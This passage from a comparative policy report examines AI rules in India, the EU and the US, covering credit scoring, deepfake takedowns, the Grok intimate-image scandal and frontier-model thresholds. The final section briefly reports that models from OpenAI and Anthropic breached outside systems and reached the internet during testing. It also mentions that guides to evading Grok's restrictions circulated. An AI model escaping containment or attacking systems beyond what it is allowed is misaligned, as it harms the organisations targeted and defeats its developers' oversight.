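| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
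| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, and national authorities' enforcement powers |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and on child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products |

National Law Review warned companies not to treat the Omnibus as a general pause, and the table supports this, although for the Munich bank the Omnibus comes close to one. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) adds that even the enforcement powers have little practical effect until each member state has set up its authority.

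The delay may also have a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already in use when the duties start is exempt from most of them unless its design later changes significantly. The Munich bank could therefore avoid most of the duties by launching its model in November 2027 and keeping the same design. But banks retrain scoring models as borrowers' circumstances change, and lawyers will probably argue about how much retraining counts as a significant design change.

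### India's six categories of risk

In the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the drafting committee sorted risks by kind instead of by level:

1. Malicious uses, such as deepfakes or the deliberate corruption of a model's data
2. Bias and discrimination, such as an employment decision that relies on inaccurate data
3. Transparency failures, such as building a system with people's personal data without their consent
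4. Systemic risks, such as disruption when a few companies dominate the market
5. Loss of control over AI systems
6. Threats to national security, including cyberattacks and autonomous weapons

The committee also asked for special protection for children, because recommendation algorithms exploit their developing brains, and for women, who are the main targets of sexual deepfakes.

The Mumbai bank cannot tell from this list what it has to do, because its model fits three categories and none of them comes with a duty. The model might discriminate, and the developer might have trained it on data that people never agreed to share. If most Indian banks bought the same model, they would all make the same mistakes, which is a systemic risk.

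Duties are supposed to follow from a later framework for assessing and classifying risks that reflects India's "unique social, economic, and cultural context". India has good reason to want its own framework, because a foreign checklist might omit risks that matter there. An American test for lending bias looks mainly at race and sex. In India a surname can reveal a person's caste or religion, and a model could learn to give applicants with certain surnames lower scores without anyone intending it.

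The national incident database would supply the evidence. The committee took its definition of an incident from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An incident is an event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to a specific harm, such as injury, property damage or a human rights violation. Sector regulators could run smaller databases in a common format to feed the national one. Companies, public bodies and individuals could all file reports. To encourage companies to report, the system would protect confidentiality and accept reports "without the threat of penalties".

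A year later, there is little sign of either the framework or the database, although the evidence is indirect. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) listed what the government had achieved by September: a working data protection act, the deepfake rules, the Reserve Bank's committee report on AI in finance and a new AI safety institute. He mentioned no national risk classification or incident database. One op-ed is not conclusive, but Pattanaik was trying to be fair to the government and would have had reason to include them.

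India requires organisations to report one type of AI incident. Since 2022 its computer emergency team, CERT-In, has required them to report cyberattacks within six hours, including attacks on AI systems. The committee wanted to build on this rule, but it doesn't cover harm that occurs without an attack. For example, a bank wouldn't have to report to CERT-In that its model, working as designed, had unfairly rejected thousands of people.

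### Who collects the evidence of harm

The committee put the risk framework among its short-term priorities and the incident system among its medium-term ones. India would therefore write an evidence-based framework before it had a system for collecting the evidence. Officials could sensibly start with a rough version based on foreign research and improve it as incident reports come in, but the first version would rest on the same kind of judgement that EU lawmakers used for Annex III.

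The larger difficulty is that much of the evidence comes from tests and records that companies have little reason to produce unless required to. Suppose the Mumbai bank's model underrates reliable borrowers from one community. To discover this, the bank would have to compare its decisions across communities and know whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It can't observe that, because it never lent to them. It could find out by lending to a random sample of applicants below the threshold and waiting to see who repaid, but some would default, and few banks will accept those losses to supply a voluntary database.

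Removing penalties does not help much with this, because it works when people know that something went wrong and are afraid to admit it. American pilots, for example, can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA in return for limited protection from punishment. A pilot who nearly hits another aircraft usually knows it, but the Mumbai bank cannot tell that anything went wrong, because the rejected application looks like all the others.

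Pattanaik's main example, from a 2024 Al Jazeera investigation, shows how this can happen in government too. A widow in Hyderabad lost her family's subsidised rice because Samagra Vedika, a computer system belonging to the state of Telangana, had wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller, to a car owner with a similar name. Thousands of other families also lost their benefits. Officials trusted the system and left families to prove they were poor. A department that believes it has caught a car owner claiming subsidised rice would count the case as a success and have no incident to report.

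The committee wanted individuals to be able to report incidents, so the widow could have reported the case herself if the database had existed. But she would first have had to learn that software was involved. The committee also wanted companies to keep their complaint systems separate from the incident database. This makes some sense, since complaints need answers while incident reports need analysis. Still, people who are rejected are most likely to turn up in the complaint systems, and the committee proposed no automatic way to pass complaints on to the database.

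EU lawmakers avoided the circularity by listing certain uses as dangerous without waiting for harm to occur. Some of the systems on that list, Annex III, will never harm anyone, but their developers will still have to pay for the paperwork. The European Commission can add or remove uses, and it will have better evidence for doing so once developers must report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights. The reporting duty depends on the high-risk rules, so it will not produce any reports on credit scoring before December 2027.

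Neither system records the harm done when strict rules delay a useful AI model. In August 2026 the governor of the Reserve Bank, Sanjay Malhotra, told banks that AI could approve loans that humans would have refused, and called the technology "a capability to be responsibly harnessed" (quoted in TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans*). Many Indians have no credit history, and a loan officer may reject them for that reason alone. If strict rules delay a model that would have approved them, they go without the loan, and nobody files an AI incident report. This is the best argument for India's caution about regulating too early. It is also an argument for testing, because a bank must measure whom its model approves to show that it approves more reliable borrowers.

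A government could require tests and records for a few important uses and postpone the other duties. Indian regulators have come closest to doing this in banking.

### What the Reserve Bank expects in Mumbai

The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025) is the source of the seven sutras. FREE-AI stands for Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence. Four of the FREE-AI committee's eight members, including Matthan, also sat on the committee that wrote the Guidelines, which helps explain why the two documents are similar.

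The FREE-AI committee made 26 recommendations. Some are for the authorities, such as shared computing infrastructure, a regulatory sandbox, and a more tolerant approach to compliance for low-risk AI. Others are for lenders, which should each have a board-approved AI policy, extend their audits and product approvals to AI, control their models from development to retirement, and tell customers when they are dealing with AI.

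None of the 26 recommendations binds a bank by itself. When the Reserve Bank published the report, the bank described it as a framework "to guide" the use of AI. However, EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the Reserve Bank issued guidance on model risk that takes up several of the recommendations for lenders.

The June draft, the Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), sets out the steps in detail. Before launching its scoring model, the Mumbai bank should:

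1. Have its board approve a framework for managing the risks of all its models.
2. Investigate the software company, and sign a contract that provides technical documentation and gives both the bank and its supervisor the right to audit.
3. Add the model to an inventory. Staff should not use any model that is missing from it.
4. Assign the model a risk tier, based on its importance, its complexity, its possible effects on consumers and how much the bank relies on it.
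5. Have people who did not build the model, and will not use it, validate it independently, whatever certificates the seller provides.
6. Test it for unfair treatment of customer groups, and decide how explainable its results need to be.
7. Get approval from the board's risk committee if the model is in the high-risk tier.
8. Put people in charge who can overrule the model or shut it down.

EconoTimes confirms that the final version includes the board-approved framework, the risk tiers, the independent validation, the committee's approval and the human oversight.

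This is stricter than the AI Act in one respect, because the Mumbai bank should do its own check of the model, while the Munich bank may largely rely on the developer's declaration that the model meets the requirements. The Reserve Bank's draft also defines a model very broadly. It gives the example of a spreadsheet for pricing loans, which counts as a model once a bank uses it to set interest rates.

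The Reserve Bank is more flexible about explanations. If nobody can fully explain how a model reaches its results, a bank may still use it with extra testing and monitoring, or limits on what it does. If the seller will not disclose enough about its model, the bank should identify and reduce the resulting risks, for instance by using the model less.

It is less clear whether these steps bind the bank. Almost every sentence of the draft uses "should", and the Reserve Bank wrote that it was meant to help lenders strengthen their own risk management, although Reuters' *RBI proposes guidelines for banks to manage AI risks* (2026) described the steps as rules that banks "must" follow. If the guidance conflicts with one of the Reserve Bank's Directions, which are binding, the Direction prevails. Even so, a bank would be unwise to treat the guidance like a voluntary code from MeitY, because the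 Reserve Bank can inspect any bank and issue binding orders to it, and its examiners will probably compare what they find with the guidance.

In July 2026 the Reserve Bank proposed that each lender set up a board-level committee on data governance, with standards for data quality, according to ANI's *RBI's New Data Governance Rules for Banks, NBFCs* (2026). The Reserve Bank has also said it may add requirements specific to AI but has given no date.

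The guidance only partly solves the problem of evidence. A bank that follows it will test for bias and keep records, including of incidents and near misses. But under the draft, banks would report breaches to the board's risk committee and would have no duty to report AI incidents to the Reserve Bank. The FREE-AI report includes a sample form for such incident reports. Unless the Reserve Bank requires lenders to use a similar form, most of what Indian banks learn about their models will stay inside the banks.

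### American credit law and Colorado's new statute

The nearest American equivalent to a national framework is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published in January 2023. It groups the work into four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (identify what could go wrong and for whom), measure (test for it) and manage (act on the results). NIST did not sort uses into levels or say how much risk is acceptable, so each organisation decides that for itself. A voluntary framework can still acquire legal force through other laws. Colorado's first AI law, for example, would have given some companies a legal defence if they followed NIST's framework.

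The Denver bank's main legal duties are much older than modern AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, religion, sex, age and several other characteristics, with no exception for software. It covers a Muslim applicant whose name counted against him. It is much less clear whether the statutes that the Indian committee listed for hiring would cover such a case.

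The 1974 law is weaker against indirect discrimination. An AI model rarely contains an instruction to reject Black applicants and is more likely to penalise something correlated with race, such as a postcode. Lawyers use the term disparate impact when a rule that looks neutral disadvantages a particular group. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Federal rules also generally forbid lenders to ask personal loan applicants about their race, so a bank that wants to test for racial bias usually has to estimate race from surnames and addresses.

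US federal bank regulators also have guidance on models, and they replaced their 2011 version in April 2026, according to *SR 26-2 Is Here* (2026), a post on the blog My Daily Executive. The new version is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes simple arithmetic and generative AI. The Reserve Bank's guidance applies to lenders of every size and covers pricing spreadsheets and generative AI. So on paper, India expects more of small lenders than the US federal government does.

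Colorado came closest to copying the EU. Its 2024 law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out annual impact assessments. The law that replaced it in May 2026 "eliminates the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination", according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that it also drops the annual assessments.

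Colorado's replacement law applies when software that processes personal data materially influences an important decision about someone. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists jobs, housing, insurance, health care and lending among the areas covered. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautioned that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. The state's attorney general has until the same day to adopt rules on what companies must disclose, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. Companies may therefore get the details just as the duties begin.

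Before launching its model, the Denver bank should:

1. Validate it as the federal guidance recommends, especially if the bank is large.
2. Make sure that it does not use race, religion or other forbidden characteristics, and look for substitutes such as postcodes.
3. Check that it can produce specific reasons for each rejection, because federal law requires the bank to give them.
4. From January 2027, notify applicants before using the model, keep records for three years, and set up a way for people to correct their data and ask for human review. These duties are in the summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*.

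The bank does not have to register the model or assess its effect on fundamental rights. Colorado's legislators kept the duties that help individuals after a decision but dropped most of those meant to prevent bad decisions.

### Rejected applicants and inspectors

The banks also differ in what they owe an applicant they turn down, and in who can examine the model:

| | What a rejected applicant must be told | Who may inspect the model |
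|---|---|---|
| Mumbai | The main reasons, under an older Reserve Bank code for banks that does not mention AI | The Reserve Bank |
| Munich | That the decision relied on automated processing, and how to contest it and get a human assessment. Once the high-risk rules apply, she can also ask what role the AI system played | The financial supervisor, BaFin, and the data protection authority |
| Denver | The specific main reasons, and which credit bureau supplied any report the bank used. From January 2027, also a plain-language explanation under Colorado's law | Federal or state bank examiners, and Colorado's attorney general when enforcing the state law |

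The AI Act's high-risk duties are a year away, but the applicant in Munich already has strong rights under the GDPR and a consumer credit directive that member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. The EU, like India, relies on existing financial and data protection law in this area, but the EU's existing law gives the applicant more rights.

A loan applicant in Mumbai depends on a 2007 Reserve Bank rule requiring banks to give rejected applicants the main reasons in writing. The June 2026 draft says that a bank's complaints system should handle grievances about models that deal with consumers, and that customers talking to an AI system should be able to switch to a person. That option may not cover an applicant whose bank scored her application in the background, because she may not be talking to an AI system. The draft does not add a right to an explanation of the model's decision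 or to a human review of it.

Explanations have limits in India, the EU and the US. A bank may truthfully tell an applicant that her debts are too high for her income, but she cannot compare her case with others, and neither can a rejected job applicant. Only someone with access to thousands of decisions can detect a pattern of discrimination, so the power to inspect matters more for detecting it than the right to an explanation.

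The three systems take fairly similar approaches to inspection. The AI Act will give authorities access to the developer's documentation and data and, in limited circumstances, to the source code. American bank examiners can inspect a bank's models and many of the services it buys from other companies. The Reserve Bank's draft would have Indian banks secure similar access through supplier contracts, which may be difficult for a small lender that buys from a large foreign developer.

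In lending, the Reserve Bank of India expects more checks before launch than American regulators do, and it expects them now, while the EU's high-risk duties are still a year away. India's approach to lending therefore does not fall midway between a strict EU and a permissive US. Its main weaknesses are that the Reserve Bank mostly writes "should" rather than "must" and gives rejected applicants few protections specific to AI.

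But India's approach depends on a sector having a powerful supervisor, as banking does in every country. Annex III of the AI Act also covers software that screens job applicants or decides who receives public benefits, and Colorado's new law covers employment and essential government services. In India, no equivalent of the Reserve Bank checks the models of an employer that rejects candidates by algorithm, or of the Telangana department that stopped the widow's rice.

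## Labelling and removing deepfakes

India regulates deepfakes more strictly than any other use of AI. On 10 February 2026, MeitY amended the IT Rules of 2021, which govern online platforms, and gave companies ten days to comply. The EU and the US also have rules on synthetic media (images, audio or video made or altered with AI), but the EU's labelling duties fall on those who make the material, and the main US federal law covers only intimate images.

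### What counts as synthetic media in India

MeitY uses the term "synthetically generated information". Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, on a government portal, defines this as audio, images and video that someone created or altered with a computer. The material must appear real and show a person or event in a way that people would probably take for a real person or event.

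If a fraudster made a video in which the head of a Mumbai bank seemed to announce that the bank had run out of money, the video would fit the definition. So would an audio clip that imitated her voice. A cartoon of her on a sinking ship would not fit, and neither would an AI-written article about the bank's collapse, because MeitY's FAQs exclude pure text, as *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, explains.

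The definition also leaves out three kinds of ordinary work:

- routine editing, such as correcting colours or reducing noise, that does not misrepresent the original
- documents, presentations and teaching materials that people prepare in good faith, unless the result is a false document such as a forged certificate
- subtitles, translations, audio descriptions and similar aids that leave the substance of a recording alone

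Obvious parody falls outside the definition, but Nishith Desai Associates warn that it is unclear whether realistic satire and re-enactments do too, since people differ on what they would mistake for the real thing.

### What platforms have to do

Some synthetic media is unlawful even with a label: child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images, forged documents, material that helps people obtain or make weapons or explosives, and deceptive depictions of real people or events. The bank video belongs to the last category. A service that lets people create or share synthetic media must take reasonable technical measures, including automated ones, to keep prohibited material out.

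Services must prominently label permitted synthetic media. For audio, this means a notice at the start. Where technically feasible, they must also embed permanent metadata or another marker that identifies the service used to make the file. They may not let users remove the label or the marker.

Large platforms, which Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* defines as those with more than five million users in India, have extra duties before they publish a post:

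1. Ask the user whether the material is synthetic.
2. Check the answer by technical means, for example by reading the file's metadata.
3. Label the post if either the user or the check indicates that it is synthetic.

The second step matters most because the fraudster with the bank video will answer "no". It also requires platforms to examine honest users' uploads in order to find the false answers.

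The amendments shortened the deadlines for removing content and answering complaints, which Nishith Desai Associates list:

| What the platform receives | Old deadline | Deadline since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or government notice about unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint from the person shown about nudity, a sexual image or impersonation, including altered images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
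| A request to remove certain other prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

These deadlines apply to all content, including genuine photographs and ordinary text (news explainer carried by LexisNexis, 2026). The amendments therefore changed the law on online speech in general, although officials mostly present them as rules on deepfakes.

A platform that fails in these duties can lose its safe harbour, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). Unlike a fine, this lets a victim or a prosecutor pursue the platform over the post itself. A large platform is at fault if it "knowingly" allowed prohibited or unlabelled material. MeitY did not define knowledge, however, and Nishith Desai Associates could not tell whether an honest failure to detect a deepfake would meet that standard.

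### The October 2025 draft and the later proposals

MeitY's October 2025 draft would have required a label covering at least 10% of the picture or, for audio, 10% of the running time, according to the law firm Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*. The final text requires only a prominent label and lets the platform choose its size and format.

MeitY also loosened the definition, which in the draft could have covered AI-written text. The final version is stricter in other respects. The draft, as worded in Mondaq's *2025 IT Rules Amendment*, let a service choose between a visible label and embedded metadata, while the final version requires both where feasible. The draft applied only to services that help people make synthetic media, but the final rules also cover services that merely carry it, which may include messaging apps and cloud storage.

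On 30 March 2026 MeitY published a draft second amendment, and in April it added a proposal that the label stay on screen for the whole video. ThePrint noted that a disclosure in the opening seconds would no longer be enough. The ministry gave the public until 7 May to comment.

Another part of the draft has little to do with deepfakes but would change how India governs AI. It would require platforms to follow MeitY's advisories, guidelines and codes of practice as part of their due diligence, according to Mondaq, so platforms that ignored one could lose their immunity. The March 2024 advisory, which demanded government permission for unreliable AI models, had no clear legal force, but under the proposed rule a similar advisory could bind platforms on the day MeitY issued it. Amnesty International's *Submission on Draft Amendments* (2026) called for the ministry to withdraw the whole draft.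 In August an official said MeitY might bring the part on advisories into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026).

### Labels in the EU and removals in the US

Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers to mark the images, audio, video and text their systems generate so that software can recognise them as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. It also requires deployers that publish a deepfake to tell people that it is one. For satire and art, the notice can be discreet enough not to spoil the work. AI-written text needs a notice only if it informs the public about matters of public interest and no human editor has taken responsibility for it.

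These duties began on 2 August 2026, although the Digital Omnibus gave developers of generators already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. A company that breaches them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The European Commission also had independent experts draft a voluntary code of practice on how to comply, and planned to finish it by June 2026. The first draft, from December 2025, proposed a common icon for labels and recommended combining metadata with an invisible watermark, because neither survives every kind of copying. Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with Article 50.

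The Act has a gap where India's rules are strictest. Someone who makes a deepfake for personal amusement does not count as a deployer, and Article 50 does not require the platform where they post it to check for a label. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to act promptly when notified of illegal content, give the user reasons for a removal and offer a way to contest it. It sets no general deadline in hours. A separate EU regulation sets a one-hour deadline for terrorist content, so India's three-hour deadline has a precedent in EU law, but only for one narrow and dangerous category.

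The US federal law is narrower. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC can seek civil penalties from platforms that do not comply. Congress required no labels, and the video of the bank's head would fall outside the Act because it is not sexual.

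Nearly every US state punishes sexual deepfakes, and about half have laws on deceptive deepfakes of election candidates. Since August 2026 California has required the developers of popular image, video and audio generators to embed hidden markers in their output and offer a free tool that detects them. Large platforms there must start showing users the information in such markers in January 2027. States have less power than MeitY to make platforms remove political deepfakes. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that would have required platforms to remove some election material, because a federal statute protects them from liability for users' posts.

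### The Grok images

In late December 2025 users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot of X's sister company xAI, would edit photos of real people on request. Many asked it to undress women. The victims included celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026). *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more, a figure that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample.

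#### India

MeitY wrote to X on 2 January 2026 under the Information Technology Act and the IT Rules as they stood before the February amendments. It demanded that X remove the images, review Grok's safeguards and report back within 72 hours, and warned that X could otherwise lose its safe harbour. The ministry also cited the duty to report certain offences to the authorities, a duty that Nishith Desai Associates note already existed.

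X got a short extension, and the ministry found its first reply inadequate. Indian officials said that by 11 January X had admitted its mistake, blocked about 3,500 pieces of content and deleted more than 600 accounts. X gave in within nine days, before any court had to rule on its immunity.

MeitY achieved this under the old rules, which weakens the argument that it needed shorter deadlines to make a platform respond. The episode better supports the duty to prevent prohibited images, because the old rules dealt mainly with what platforms host, and people may save a fake nude before a platform removes it.

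#### The EU

The Commission relied on the Digital Services Act because the AI Act's transparency duties did not yet apply. Those duties would have done little to help anyway, since a label does not stop a woman's neighbours from looking at a fake nude of her. On 8 January 2026 the Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok, and on 26 January it opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform.

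Vergnolle found that it had not. The Act requires very large platforms to report on such risks every year, and none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but the investigation was still open on 3 December 2026. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission had fined X €120 million in late 2025, before the scandal, partly over its blue checkmarks.

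EU lawmakers finished sooner, responding to the scandal by adding a ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent to the Digital Omnibus. The ban took effect on 2 December. Vergnolle questions whether a new ban was the best response when the Commission had yet to enforce existing law. The Commission's slow pace is partly justified, since a fine has to withstand a court challenge from X, while MeitY only had to send a letter. But the EU's procedure has so far done very little for the victims.

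#### The US

In January, the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty was still four months from taking effect, so the states acted. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. Two days later he sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing the images, citing state laws on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Victims also sued the company.

In July 2026 xAI sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that the company was at the same time facing suits that blamed xAI itself for what Grok produced. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a stock market filing, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels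 non consentis* (2026).

#### What the company changed

*Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that Grok was still producing sexualised images of well-known women and minors on 7 January. X then limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The restrictions followed simultaneous pressure from several governments, so they cannot be attributed to any one of them.

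In June, Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, and guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly, as Clubic reported. India had obtained the quickest removals, but neither its letter nor the European and American investigations had reliably stopped people from making the images.

### Lawful posts that platforms remove

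Critics of India's rules object that short deadlines lead platforms to remove lawful speech. The three-hour deadline leaves a person little time to judge whether a video is a deceptive deepfake or a joke about a minister, so platforms will rely on software, as Singh (2026) explains in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*. Platforms also have more to lose by keeping a post than by deleting it, because they risk their immunity if they keep an unlawful post, while the amendments protect them if they remove a post to comply with the rules.

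In August 2026 a parliamentary committee warned Meta that it could lose its safe harbour unless its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised for the company's brief removal of a video by Prime Minister Modi, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026). Most users whose posts are removed do not have this kind of political support.

The best evidence for the objection concerns Rule 4(4), which MeitY rewrote in the same amendments. According to *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026), large platforms were previously asked to "endeavour" to use automated tools. They must now find and block anything "exactly identical" to material they have already removed on official orders, so one order can lead to thousands of removals.

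Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, compared with 41,357 in the previous six months. The total includes both genuine and synthetic posts, so it does not measure how common deepfakes are. Meta attributed the increase to automated detection of identical copies rather than to more government orders. A large increase was predictable because the rule is meant to catch copies. Many of the 5.44 million items may well be unlawful, but the total alone does not show how many were restricted by mistake.

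Individual cases suggest that some harmless posts were blocked. The youth wing of the opposition Congress party asked the Delhi High Court on 25 November to strike down Rule 4(4). *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court* (Jha, 2026) reports that the blocked posts listed in the petition included birthday wishes, a wedding invitation and tributes to a former prime minister. All of them carried the name or photograph of Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition. The party alleges that Meta uses these as keywords. Meta's software may instead match a single photograph from a post that officials had ordered the company to remove, and then block harmless posts that reuse it. Even an exact copy can be lawful in a new context, as when a newspaper shows a deepfake to expose it.

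Meta opposed the petition on 3 December. Its lawyer argued that the challenge to the law was a matter between the central government and the petitioner (Biswas, 2026, *Meta opposes IYC plea in Delhi HC*). The next hearing is on 18 January 2027. The legal news site LiveLaw brought its own challenge after Instagram restricted two of its videos about Supreme Court proceedings, and the court issued notice in that case on 19 November (LiveLaw, 2026). Neither case has produced a decision on the rule.

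In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, the government's main power to block online content, because it was limited to narrow grounds such as public order and had safeguards. Officials had to give written reasons, and the person who posted the material could have a chance to respond. According to Sinha, the government has since built a second route without those limits. Central and state agencies, including the police, can use an online portal called Sahyog to send platforms notices about anything they consider unlawful. They sent about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, 82% of them from state authorities. X challenged the portal, but the Karnataka High Court dismissed its case in September 2025.

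Outsiders can check very little of the removal process. *Delimitation bill posts to book cover* (Surya, 2026) reports that a freedom of information request about notices on the Sahyog portal went unanswered, and that only one Delhi police station replied to similar questions. The Youth Congress says it never saw an order or reasons for any of its blocked posts. Without these, a user can hardly argue that the official or the software made a mistake.

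The government replies that speed matters more. Officials told Singh that 36 hours was too slow once a post had gone viral. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reported that Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, defended the shorter deadlines in parliament in August 2026 as part of a stronger framework against deepfakes. MeitY can also point out that official notices must now give reasons, though these go to the platform and may never reach the user.

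The argument for fast removal is convincing for fake nudes, because the harm grows by the hour, the complaint comes from the person shown, and a moderator can usually see what is wrong with the image. It is much less convincing for political posts, where an official may have an interest in the removal and the platform has to make a legal judgement. MeitY could have kept the two-hour deadline for intimate images and given platforms longer for everything else. The American rule covers only intimate images and gives platforms 48 hours from the victim's request. Critics still fear that people will use false complaints to remove lawful material.

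### Labels that come off

Labels are easy to remove. A user can crop out a visible one, and a screenshot usually doesn't keep the metadata. India's ban on removing markers binds platforms, so it does not apply to a fraudster who edits the file at home or makes it with software that never added a marker. A fraudster can remove or avoid the marks that the AI Act requires in the same ways, so labelling works best for content from people who don't mean to deceive.

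A labelling rule that is only partly followed could make deepfakes more convincing, because viewers used to seeing labels may assume that an unlabelled video is real. Nishith Desai Associates, by contrast, warn that cautious platforms may label so much that users start to ignore the labels.

MeitY is adding further safeguards. Large platforms have to check what users declare, and the proposed continuous label would at least remain visible if someone cut only the first seconds of a video. The government has also introduced detection tools called Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, according to IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026). But detection software misses some deepfakes, and a platform that sets it to catch nearly all of them will also label some genuine videos as fake. A politician caught on camera could then use the label to deny what the video shows.

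### Whether these rules are light-touch

The labelling rules on their own could be considered light-touch regulation. They address a specific harm and exempt most ordinary uses of AI, and MeitY dropped the fixed-size label after companies objected. Nobody needs permission to release an image generator. A developer that is not an intermediary has no duties under these rules, whereas the AI Act requires developers to mark their output regardless of where people later post it.

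The rest of the package is not light-touch. Large platforms must check uploads before publication, answer official notices within three hours and search for copies of content they have removed. Outside narrow areas such as terrorist content, neither the EU nor the US federal government imposes such short deadlines on platforms. Much of the package also applies to speech that has nothing to do with AI. Pattanaik points out that Parliament never voted on these rules, and the draft second amendment shows that MeitY is already considering tightening them.

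## Setting rules for the most capable models

India's deepfake rules cover what people make with AI and where they post it, but not dangers in the model itself. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both cases arose from the companies' own tests, which rules for users and platforms do not cover.

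A government can require tests, a safety report or a licence before a developer releases a model, and can require incident reports or order the model off the market afterwards. The EU and two US states have passed laws on the most capable models. The US federal government has relied on export controls and voluntary agreements, and India has relied on advice.

### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or individual calculations, to train it. A common rule of thumb gives the approximate number for a large language model:

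training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is under the threshold. Doubling the amount of text raises the total to about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over it.

Developers can apply this test before training starts, but computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better training data or more time to work on each answer can make a small model more capable. The European Commission can therefore classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can try to show that the model poses no such risk.

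California set its threshold ten times higher than the EU's, at 10^26 operations, and reserved most duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This exempts universities and startups from those duties, but it would also exempt a well-funded laboratory with a dangerous model and few customers. The classified federal test of cyber capabilities measures the danger more directly. India has no legal definition of a frontier model, and none of its current rules depends on one.

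### What the EU requires

Since August 2025, developers that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

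The developer of a model with systemic risk must also:

1. Notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.
3. Assess and reduce the systemic risks.
4. Report serious incidents without undue delay.
5. Protect the model against theft and tampering.

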